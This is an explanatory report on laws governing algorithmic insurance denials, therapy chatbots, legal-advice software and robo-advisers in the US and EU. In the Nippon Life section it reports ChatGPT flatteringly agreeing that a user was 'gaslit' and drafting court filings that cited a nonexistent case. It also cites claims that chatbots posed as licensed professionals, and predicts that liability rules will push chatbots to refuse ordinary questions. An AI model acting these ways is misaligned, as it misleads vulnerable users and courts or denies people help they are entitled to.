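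SB 1120, which also covers reviews after treatment, requires the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history, which nobody could do in 1.2 seconds. An insurer might avoid this requirement by calling a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis a billing error instead of a finding about medical necessity. That would be legitimate if the clinic had typed the wrong code, but not if the code was right and Cigna's list treated the test as unnecessary for that diagnosis.

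Georgetown Law's *declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* records that patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine how Cigna's doctors worked. In May 2025 Georgetown's tracker still listed the case as in briefing.

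### The Medicare Advantage rules

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. In 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules on refusals for coverage starting in January 2024. An insurer must base its decision on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other professional with expertise appropriate to that care must review the case. If the patient asks for reconsideration, a different physician must decide.

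In February 2024 CMS explained to insurers how this applies to software. An algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, but the insurer can't end coverage solely because the predicted date has arrived. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the criteria.

Suppose software predicts that a patient with a broken hip will need 20 days of care. On day 20, the patient still can't climb stairs and lives alone on the third floor. Even if the prediction was accurate for the average patient with that injury, it doesn't justify ending payment for this patient's care.

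### nH Predict

That distinction is central to the dispute over nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used AI "in place of real medical professionals" (complaint quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*).

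UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes an arrangement much like the one California requires, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not refuse it. The company says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who have eight to twelve weeks of training and decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

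Even on this account, coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay, although UnitedHealth says that they remain responsible for the schedule. The schedule can affect the outcome even if the physician judges each case honestly and never sees the prediction, because more reviews create more chances for a wrong refusal. If each review carries an independent 5% risk of a wrong refusal, a patient has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal over two reviews and about a 19% chance over four.

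Pressure on staff would matter more. The news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator with that target would have the authority to approve a longer stay but a strong reason not to. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide.

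The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denials of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. But UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

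The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the 90% rate can't be applied to the other 99,800. The rate is still worrying, because many people with good cases may be too ill to appeal. UnitedHealth notes in its brief that patients receive a detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if they appeal.

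No court has decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare statute displaces them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore concerns what UnitedHealth promised and won't settle whether the tool complies with the Medicare rules. Most of the current wording of those rules also came too late to apply to many of the plaintiffs, whose denials date from 2022 to March 2024.

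On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether nH Predict was designed to replace physicians' decisions and on how care coordinators are evaluated and paid. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The pay records are probably more useful than the code for judging the human role.

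In August the parties were arguing over a late defence against damages based on premiums, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion to represent all affected members. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

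### Software that advises the doctor

An insurer's reviewer works for the company that pays the bill. A treating doctor who uses software has different incentives, and federal law gives that doctor more trust. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some clinical software out of the definition of a medical device, and so out of regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

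1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health-care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely "primarily" on it.

The fourth condition is a threshold like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because having a capable human in the process exempts the software from regulation. But the exemption depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends. A program that suggests an antibiotic can qualify if it shows the lab result, the patient's allergies and the guideline it applied. It remains exempt even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading that information.

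In its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and where it is unreliable. The agency also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional has no time to review the recommendation. A warning that a patient may go into shock within minutes therefore needs FDA oversight even if it comes with an excellent explanation. The privacy rules in California and Colorado, by contrast, don't mention time.

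The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options, and a single recommendation could make it a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

The change removes an incentive for developers to pad a list with treatments that no doctor would choose. It also removes a prompt to compare drugs, since a doctor who sees only one can agree without considering others. The developer decides, before the doctor does, that only one option is appropriate, and that judgment may be wrong for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

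### What an Illinois therapist may delegate

The FDA exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly can't use it. States have begun to regulate such chatbots through their licensing laws. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect on 1 August 2025. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, said the act would protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI" (*Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025).

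Under Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, a therapist may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data to track progress. The therapist remains fully responsible for all of this work and must review the data analysis. Before using AI to assist with a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must give the client written notice of the tool and its purpose, and obtain the client's consent. A client's acceptance of general terms of use does not count as consent.

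AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Even with review, a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

If a client texts that they can't stop panicking, software may book an earlier appointment, but it may not reply with reassurance, because the Act counts emotional support as therapeutic communication. After the next session, it may turn the transcript into notes and propose breathing exercises for the therapist to approve, but it may not label the client's voice as anxious. A note that the client said they felt anxious should be allowed, though a summary that infers anxiety from the conversation comes close to detecting it.

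Some of the drafting is careless. Administrative support must "not involve communication", yet the examples include appointment reminders. It is also hard to see how a therapist can track one client's progress with anonymised data. Read literally, the definition of a licensed professional would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, because it leaves out physicians. Legislators more likely wanted to keep physicians outside the rules on AI.

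The Act does not define "review and approval", so a therapist could approve a plan as quickly as Cigna's doctors refused claims. There is less reason to expect this from a therapist, who has met the client, will see whether the plan works and is personally responsible if it harms the client.

The Act also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy are exempt. Therapy includes any service "to improve" someone's mental health, which could describe much of what people do with a general-purpose chatbot. A company that never presents its chatbot as a therapist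 would argue that it offers conversation rather than therapy, and it is unclear whether the Act would still apply.

### Nevada, Utah and Colorado

Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, took effect a month before Illinois's and is in some ways stricter. Companies may not offer AI programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, or claim that their AI can provide such care. Utah's House Bill 452 allows mental health chatbots, but the companies offering them must tell users they are talking to AI and may not sell users' health information. A company also gains a legal defence if it keeps and files a policy that covers, among other things, how licensed therapists took part in developing the chatbot and how risks to users are handled.

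Colorado's law on psychotherapy, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), has applied since 12 August 2026. It borrows much of Illinois's text but allows AI to take part in a therapeutic conversation if the therapist is present in real time; reading the conversation afterward is not enough. It also omits Illinois's word "anonymized" and its ban on detecting emotions.

| State | Chatbot therapy without a therapist | What a therapist may use AI for | Penalty |
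|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Banned | Support tasks; drafting plans for approval | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Banned | Administrative tasks | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Allowed, with disclosure and privacy duties | Not restricted by this law | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |
| Colorado | No one may present AI as providing psychotherapy | Support tasks; drafting plans for approval; conversation with the therapist present | Discipline of the therapist; consumer protection law for others |

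Colorado's condition requires the strictest human involvement of any of these laws, since the therapist has to be present throughout the session. AI can assist within the session, but it saves the therapist little time because the number of client hours stays the same.

The bill exempts technology that the FDA has cleared for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if the technology does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. Developers usually need clearance because their product is meant to diagnose or treat something, so this exemption does not cover an app with good evidence that it relieves depression. A separate exemption covers wellness tools that carry a disclaimer, such as mindfulness apps, even if there is no evidence that they work.

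### Referring a user in crisis

Many people discuss their mental health with chatbots not sold as therapy. Laws on these chatbots mostly require operators to direct users in crisis to outside help, rather than restrict the conversation itself. New York has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, since November 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Another California law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed health professional.

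Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines both ideas. The governor signed it on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Operators must have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service provider when they write about suicide or self-harm, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The April version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), specified a hotline, text line or similar service, but not the police. It also required escalation procedures for "repeated or severe crisis indicators".

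A referral is weaker than a handover. An automated car stops if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, but if a chatbot displays a hotline number and the user doesn't call, no human has taken over and the conversation may continue. Escalation could bring in a human, but the April text doesn't specify to whom the operator must escalate.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would at least require operators to disclose their protocols in annual reports. The description should be detailed, and could include whether and when a case goes to human review and any circumstances in which the operator detects a risk but neither offers a crisis resource nor involves a human. Operators would also have to report the number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who were actually at risk.

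That share can be low even when the detection works well. Suppose 2,000 of a million conversations involve suicidal thoughts. The software detects 90% of these, or 1,800, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,000, or 9,980. Only about 15% of its referrals are then accurate. An operator could raise the figure by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more who need help. Showing someone a hotline number unnecessarily does little harm, so the department should care more about the 200 missed conversations. The draft asks operators to explain how they measure such failures but doesn't require them to report the number. The first report is also due by 1 July 2027 but must cover all of 2027, so operators can't complete it on time.

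The two Colorado laws treat impersonation differently. House Bill 26-1195 bars any wording that "indicates or implies" that AI output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services. The Chatbot Safety Act originally had similar wording, but the version that passed only forbids operators to *state* this. It also covers doctors, lawyers and dietitians. A chatbot called "Dr Anna" that never mentions a licence might breach the first law but not the second. The draft rules narrow the difference by making it relevant whether an operator has controls against names such as "therapist" or "doctor" that would mislead a reasonable user.

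### Access to care and the case for a licence

Supporters of licensing argue that therapists, unlike chatbots, have training, a duty of confidentiality and a licence to lose. Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of both Colorado bills, called chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools" in a statement from Capitol Releases. In a separate statement from Colorado House Democrats, Mabrey said that chatbots had posed as licensed professionals and that users' emotional dependence had in some cases led to suicide. The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) cites a national study in which more than 40% of young people who asked AI for mental health advice were never directed to professional help or crisis resources.

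That last figure supports a duty to refer people more than it supports a ban. According to the same study, millions of young people had turned to AI for such advice, and some presumably did so because they couldn't find or afford a therapist. Reserving therapy for professionals doesn't give them access to one. Licensing also protects existing licence holders. According to Southern Illinois Now, the Illinois law's stated aims include protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. That is a reason to ask for evidence of the safety benefits, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

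There is also some evidence that therapy chatbots can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) compared Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, with a waiting list for adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. A waiting list is a low standard, though it is the realistic alternative for many people. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial is weaker evidence about a chatbot that runs without human backup.

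Illinois has no procedure for approving such a product, however good its results. A ban also most affects companies that openly build therapy products, since a general-purpose chatbot can keep answering the same questions under another description. Some users will move from a product that clinicians helped design to one designed without them. Utah's approach handles this better because it gives developers a reason to involve therapists and to say so publicly, but it doesn't require proof that a chatbot helps anyone. A state could require a trial like Therabot's before a company offers treatment, and require the software to transfer users at serious risk to a staffed line. The company would have to pay for enough clinicians to answer that line every night.

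## Legal and financial advice given by software

In most of the United States, only licence holders may give legal advice, a restriction Illinois also places on therapy. But anyone may publish general information about the law, so a bookshop can sell a guide to divorce without employing a lawyer. The restriction applies when someone advises a particular person on their own case. Financial regulators make a similar distinction. A website may explain what a bond fund is, but a firm that recommends one to a customer must first find out whether it suits them.

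Under this distinction, software may give general information to anyone, but advice on one person's case requires a licensed human or a firm that takes on a professional's duties. A conversation can move from one to the other without anyone noticing. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice, and it gives the number of days. The tenant then says that the notice came on Thursday and that the landlord had refused a rent payment, and asks what to write back. The software answers both questions in the same way, a few seconds apart, although a leaflet could have answered the first and the second depends on the tenant's own facts.

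### A contract generator in Germany

Under Germany's Legal Services Act, a legal service is any activity in the concrete affairs of others that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. Meyer and Luz Barreiros (2025) explain in *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* that this assessment must go beyond a schematic application of rules. Only authorised professions may provide such services for money. If anyone else does, the contract is void, the provider is liable for losses caused by bad advice, and competitors can ask a court to stop the service.

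The publisher Wolters Kluwer sold access to Smartlaw, an online contract generator. Users answered questions, partly by choosing from set answers and partly in their own words, and the program added or removed blocks of text to produce a draft contract. The publisher advertised the result as "cheaper and faster than a lawyer", but stated in its legal notice that it was not allowed to give legal advice. The Hamburg bar sued, and a court in Cologne banned the generator in 2019. An appeal court lifted the ban in 2020.

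On 9 September 2021 the Federal Court of Justice also ruled for the publisher. According to Betriebs-Berater's *Digitaler Vertragsdokumentengenerator ist zulässig* (2021), the judges accepted that the publisher was creating contracts with its software, but not that it was acting in a user's concrete matter. The publisher had written standard clauses in advance for typical situations it had imagined. As with a printed book of forms, the user's unusual circumstances do not affect the contract, so the user does not expect a legal examination of their case.

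For example, a landlord who answers that the tenant has a dog gets a clause about dogs. But if the tenant is the landlord's former spouse and has a right to live in the flat under their divorce settlement, the contract omits that right because the program has no question about it.

The Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, the city's bar association, objected that the publisher had promised much more than a book of forms. Its press statement, *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), described contracts tailored to individual needs and advertised as individual. The objection is reasonable, since customers' expectations come partly from advertising, but German law deals with advertising separately. The bar had already won a final ban on advertising the product as being as good as a lawyer's work.

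Under the ruling, Smartlaw is lawful partly because it ignores unusual facts, so a more careful program that asked about a user's divorce might come closer to an illegal legal service. The ruling is hard to apply to current chatbots. The official headnote, which Betriebs-Berater reprints, describes a program that retrieves standardised clauses according to the answers a user selects. A language model that reads a tenant's letter and writes a new reply doesn't fit this description, and its users probably do expect it to consider their case.

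### A disclaimer in Texas

In Texas, the practice of law includes giving advice out of court and any service "requiring the use of legal skill", according to Counsel Stack's *Texas § 81.101* (2026). In 1999 a federal court in Dallas applied this definition to Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that selected legal forms and adapted them to the user's answers. The program worked much like Smartlaw, but the judge held that selling it was unauthorised practice.

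The legislature overturned this result within months. The bill was a response to the Dallas ruling, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999). Under the wording reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*, the practice of law no longer includes publishing or selling books, forms, software or "similar products" if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The injunction against the program was then vacated, as Casebriefs notes.

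Supporters argued that the warning would keep consumers from being misled and that people had enough common sense to know a program was not a real attorney. A House analysis held by the Legislative Reference Library of Texas adds that the state could still act against charlatans who gave false legal advice in person.

The German court examined what the software did with a customer's facts, whereas the Texas exemption depends on a label. A label costs little, is easy to check, and lets companies sell a more careful program without extra legal risk. But it doesn't transfer anyone to a lawyer, so a tenant who can't afford one reads the warning and keeps using the software.

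It is also uncertain whether the exemption covers chatbots. In 1999 a legal program usually came on a disc, with its questions and forms already written. A chatbot that generates a new answer to each question on a company's servers looks more like a service than a product. The company could reply that legislators expressly included software distributed through websites and did not limit how the software may produce its text.

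### DoNotPay and the evidence for a robot lawyer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay, an online subscription service, of deception, so it did not need to decide what separates information from advice. DoNotPay had called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, it had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features (FTC, 2025).

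The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The FTC says the restriction covers claims to replace *any* professional service. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

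This approach concentrates on quality, which neither the Smartlaw ruling nor the Texas exemption addresses. A company could get the necessary evidence by having experienced lawyers grade 200 letters, half written by software and half by lawyers, without knowing which are which. If the software's letters scored as well as the lawyers' letters, the company could say so. However, a company that makes no such claim doesn't need to test anything, even if its customers rely on the product as they would on a lawyer.

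### What a lawyer has to check

A lawyer who uses the software is responsible for the result. Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024, addresses how closely the lawyer has to check it. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what any tool they use can and can't do, though they needn't be experts in it. They may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that requires their own judgement. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. They must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case.

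How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Ideas generated by the software need little checking, especially if it is a legal tool the lawyer has used successfully before. Before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any mistakes, including a failure to mention a controlling precedent. Checking only the cases cited in the draft would not reveal such an omission, so the lawyer has to know the law independently.

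Summarising a large set of contracts lies between these. Under the opinion, a lawyer need not read every contract if they have checked the tool's summaries by hand on a smaller group and found them accurate. If a lawyer checks 40 of 500 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%, which would mean more than 30 bad summaries among the other 460. That may be acceptable for sorting contracts by renewal date, but not for telling a buyer of the company that no customer can cancel after the sale, because a single missed clause could make that statement false.

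The ABA opinion's rules on fees also affect reviews. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing the tool may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. This lawyer has no financial reason to rush the review, unlike one working for a flat fee. The ABA also says that the same flat fee may become unreasonable once the tool makes the work much faster.

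State authorities have since added their own rules. Since 1 June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court paper in New York certifies that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, but need not disclose the use of AI, according to Legal AI Governance. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's bar has issued a formal opinion that encourages lawyers to use AI but warns against inflated bills. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines for software authorised to act by itself and for systems that deal directly with the public.

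### Is advice free speech?

If legal advice is speech, the US Constitution may limit how far a state can reserve it for lawyers. The question arose in *Upsolve v. James*, which concerns human advisers, not software, but the judges had to explain how a published guide differs from advice to one person.

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train people who are not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. The state provides a simple answer form on which defendants can tick their defences, and the volunteers would help them choose. New York law treats this help as the unauthorised practice of law. In 2022, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing that law against Upsolve, ruling that it restricted speech because of its content.

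On 9 September 2025, the Second Circuit appeals court lifted that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. It agreed that the law regulated speech but held that the law was content-neutral. The state therefore has to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test on 6 March 2026 and ruled for the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Upsolve may put its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defence, but it may not advise "a specific person about his or her individual case", because people are most likely to rely on bad advice in that situation. Kaplan accepted that New York could have required less than a full licence, but under intermediate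 scrutiny the choice belongs to the legislature. He also noted that Upsolve's volunteers could qualify for an exemption by completing two semesters of law school and working in an approved programme run by lawyers.

The distinction is easy to apply to a pamphlet, but the result is strange. A defendant may read in the guide that a debt can be too old to enforce, but a trained volunteer sitting next to them may not tell them that their own debt is too old. Defendants who are least able to apply the guide alone lose most from this rule. The state could reply that these defendants may also be the least able to recognise bad advice.

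On 30 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal from the 2025 decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Kaplan had already dismissed the suit, in an opinion that McNamara and Sanz attached to their *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026). Upsolve has appealed again, with support from the Cato Institute. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, the main question now before the Second Circuit is whether the state must produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. Groups that work for poor defendants are divided. Civil legal services organisations supported the state in the first appeal, while the National Center for Access to Justice supported Upsolve (Public Citizen, *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*).

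Neither a ruling for Upsolve nor one for the state would settle a chatbot's legal position. Even if Upsolve won, judges would first have to decide whose speech a chatbot's output is before protecting it. But software that asks for the date of the last payment and then recommends a defence does roughly what Upsolve's volunteers want to do.

### When the chatbot writes the court papers

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which was pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026, is one of the first cases about whether a chatbot is practising law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, a lawyer told her that the settlement prevented her from reopening the claim. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT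 agreed that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed more than 60 court papers written by ChatGPT, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product.

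Kalish thinks the case would be easy to decide if a friend without a licence had written the papers, because people may represent themselves in court but not others. The comparison is fair for the work itself but less convincing when we consider who is suing. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in 1841 that the licensing rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre received the advice, but her opponent is suing.

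Nippon also relies on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law forbids corporations to provide legal services. Even if Nippon loses, chatbot companies in Illinois might still face a claim under the 1917 law.

A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for any substantive response that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law and a list of other licensed professions. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that a proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A tenants' association that put a licensed model on its website would therefore bear the risk, while the much larger company that built the model might not.

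The New York bill would let injured users sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. According to its text on the New York State Senate website, telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot would not be enough to avoid liability, which is the opposite of the rule in Texas. The bill also goes much further than Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which only forbids operators from stating that output comes from a licensed professional.

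Critics in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) object that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and legal advice begins. The bill does not set a new boundary, but human advisers already have to work within the existing one. A company unsure of the boundary will probably make its chatbot refuse more questions, including some that a library leaflet would answer. The bill reached its third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026 and still needed votes in both houses and the governor's approval (Dechert, 2026).

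### What a robo-adviser has to ask

Financial regulators, by contrast, allow software to give personal advice but hold the firm to the duties of a human adviser. A robo-adviser is an online service that recommends or manages investments with little or no human contact. Under an explicit rule in EU law, using such a system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for checking that the advice suits the customer. In the United States, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in 2017 guidance that robo-advisers owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as other registered investment advisers.

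The EU's suitability rules specify what the firm must find out:

- the customer's knowledge and experience of investing,
- their financial situation, including how much they can afford to lose, and
- their objectives, including how much risk they will accept and any preference for sustainable investments.

When a questionnaire replaces a human adviser, no one notices if a customer hesitates over a question or misunderstands it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the SEC's staff therefore want firms to consider whether the questions are clear and whether customers can get explanations or examples as they answer. ESMA also tells firms to consider whether a person is available to help. The number of questions also matters. SEC examiners reported in 2021 that some robo-advisers based their advice on only a few pieces of information.

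Customers often give contradictory answers. ESMA's examples include someone who knows little about investing but wants to take large risks, and someone who is cautious but has ambitious goals. Both regulators suggest that the software either point out the conflict and invite the customer to reconsider, or flag the answers for the firm to follow up.

The alert is cheaper than the handover but easier to get around. Suppose a customer says they can't afford to lose any of their €10,000 but want a return of 12% a year. The software warns them that these answers conflict. The customer changes the first answer to "I can accept large losses", and the warning disappears, but they still can't afford the loss. An employee who calls and asks what the money is for is more likely to learn that it is for next year's tuition fees. A firm should therefore prefer the handover when a customer's answers about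 losses contradict each other.

Under the EU rules, a firm may not recommend anything if it lacks the necessary information or if none of its products is suitable. Suppose a customer has €4,000 in savings, owes €6,000 on a credit card at 20% interest and needs the savings for rent in three months. A robo-adviser with five funds can rank them by risk, but even the least risky is unsuitable for this customer. The software has to screen the customer out, which it can do only if it asks about debts and when the customer will need the money.

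The firm may then refer the customer to a human adviser, but it generally need not employ one. ESMA requires the firm to explain how far people are involved in the service and whether and how a customer can ask for a human adviser, so a clear statement that nobody is available can be enough. Having no adviser is acceptable for a person who wanted to invest and now keeps the money, but less helpful for the customer with the credit card, who needed advice about the debt.

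### The right to a person in EU financial services

Two recent EU directives go further and let customers insist on a person. Member states have to write both into national law.

Directive 2023/2673 governs financial services sold at a distance, and its rules apply from 19 June 2026. A seller must explain a proposed contract well enough for the customer to judge whether it fits their needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools, such as chatbots or robo-advice, the customer has a right to request and obtain human intervention before signing. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases", which the directive does not define. The person who responds must use the same language as the contract information the customer received.

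Suppose a saver asks a bank's chatbot whether they can withdraw money early from a two-year account if they lose their job, and the chatbot repeats the general terms. The saver can then ask for an employee, who must explain the account. The directive does not require the employee to reconsider anything, because the bank has not yet made a decision about the saver. Where other EU legislation has its own rules on explaining a product, those rules generally apply instead.

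Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to obtain human intervention from the lender if a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their view, and have both the assessment and the loan decision reviewed. A lender that refuses an application after an automated check must tell the applicant about this right.

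The word "involves" makes this right much wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. If the invented lender's clerk reviews every file properly, refused applicants probably have no right to a second review under Article 22. They do have that right under Article 18, because the software's score was part of the assessment, and they don't need the argument from SCHUFA that the score was itself the decision. However, Article 18 does not expressly require a different reviewer, so the same clerk might get the file back. Colorado's draft rules avoid this where feasible.

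Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service applies more widely but requires less. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. In the financial sector, it mainly fills gaps in the sector's own rules. A company may not make a chatbot or a recorded menu its only channel, and a customer can ask for a person at any point. The law's target is for 95% of such calls to reach someone within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

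| Law | When the customer can reach a person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2023/2673 | Before signing, if the seller uses online tools; afterwards in justified cases | Explains the contract |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | When a credit check involves automated processing | Explains, listens and reviews the decision |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | At any point in a contact with customer service | Handles the query or complaint |

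The Spanish law is the only one of the three with a waiting time, which is easy to measure. It specifies much less about what the agent can do. An agent who answers in two minutes meets the target even if they only read out the chatbot's last message. By contrast, the credit directive describes a useful review but does not specify when the applicant will get it.

### Who pays for the person

Giving customers the right to reach a person costs less than having people handle every case. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and 5% of customers ask for a person. If each call takes eight minutes, the bank needs just over 13 hours of staff time a day, or about two employees. Having staff handle all 2,000 conversations would take about 267 hours. The bank can spread the cost of the two employees over all its customers, most of whom will never need them.

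Legal software is different because it usually refers users to a lawyer they have to pay, and many of them turned to the software because they couldn't afford one. A chatbot that reaches its limit and recommends an attorney has technically handed over the case, but nobody takes it up for users who can't pay.

The alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice. Suppose 300 people sued over debts have a good defence, but 70% of them never answer the claim. Those 210 people lose cases they could have won. If software persuades all 300 to answer but gives 10% of them bad advice, only 30 lose. More people would lose than with no advice only if the software gave bad advice to more than 70% of them.

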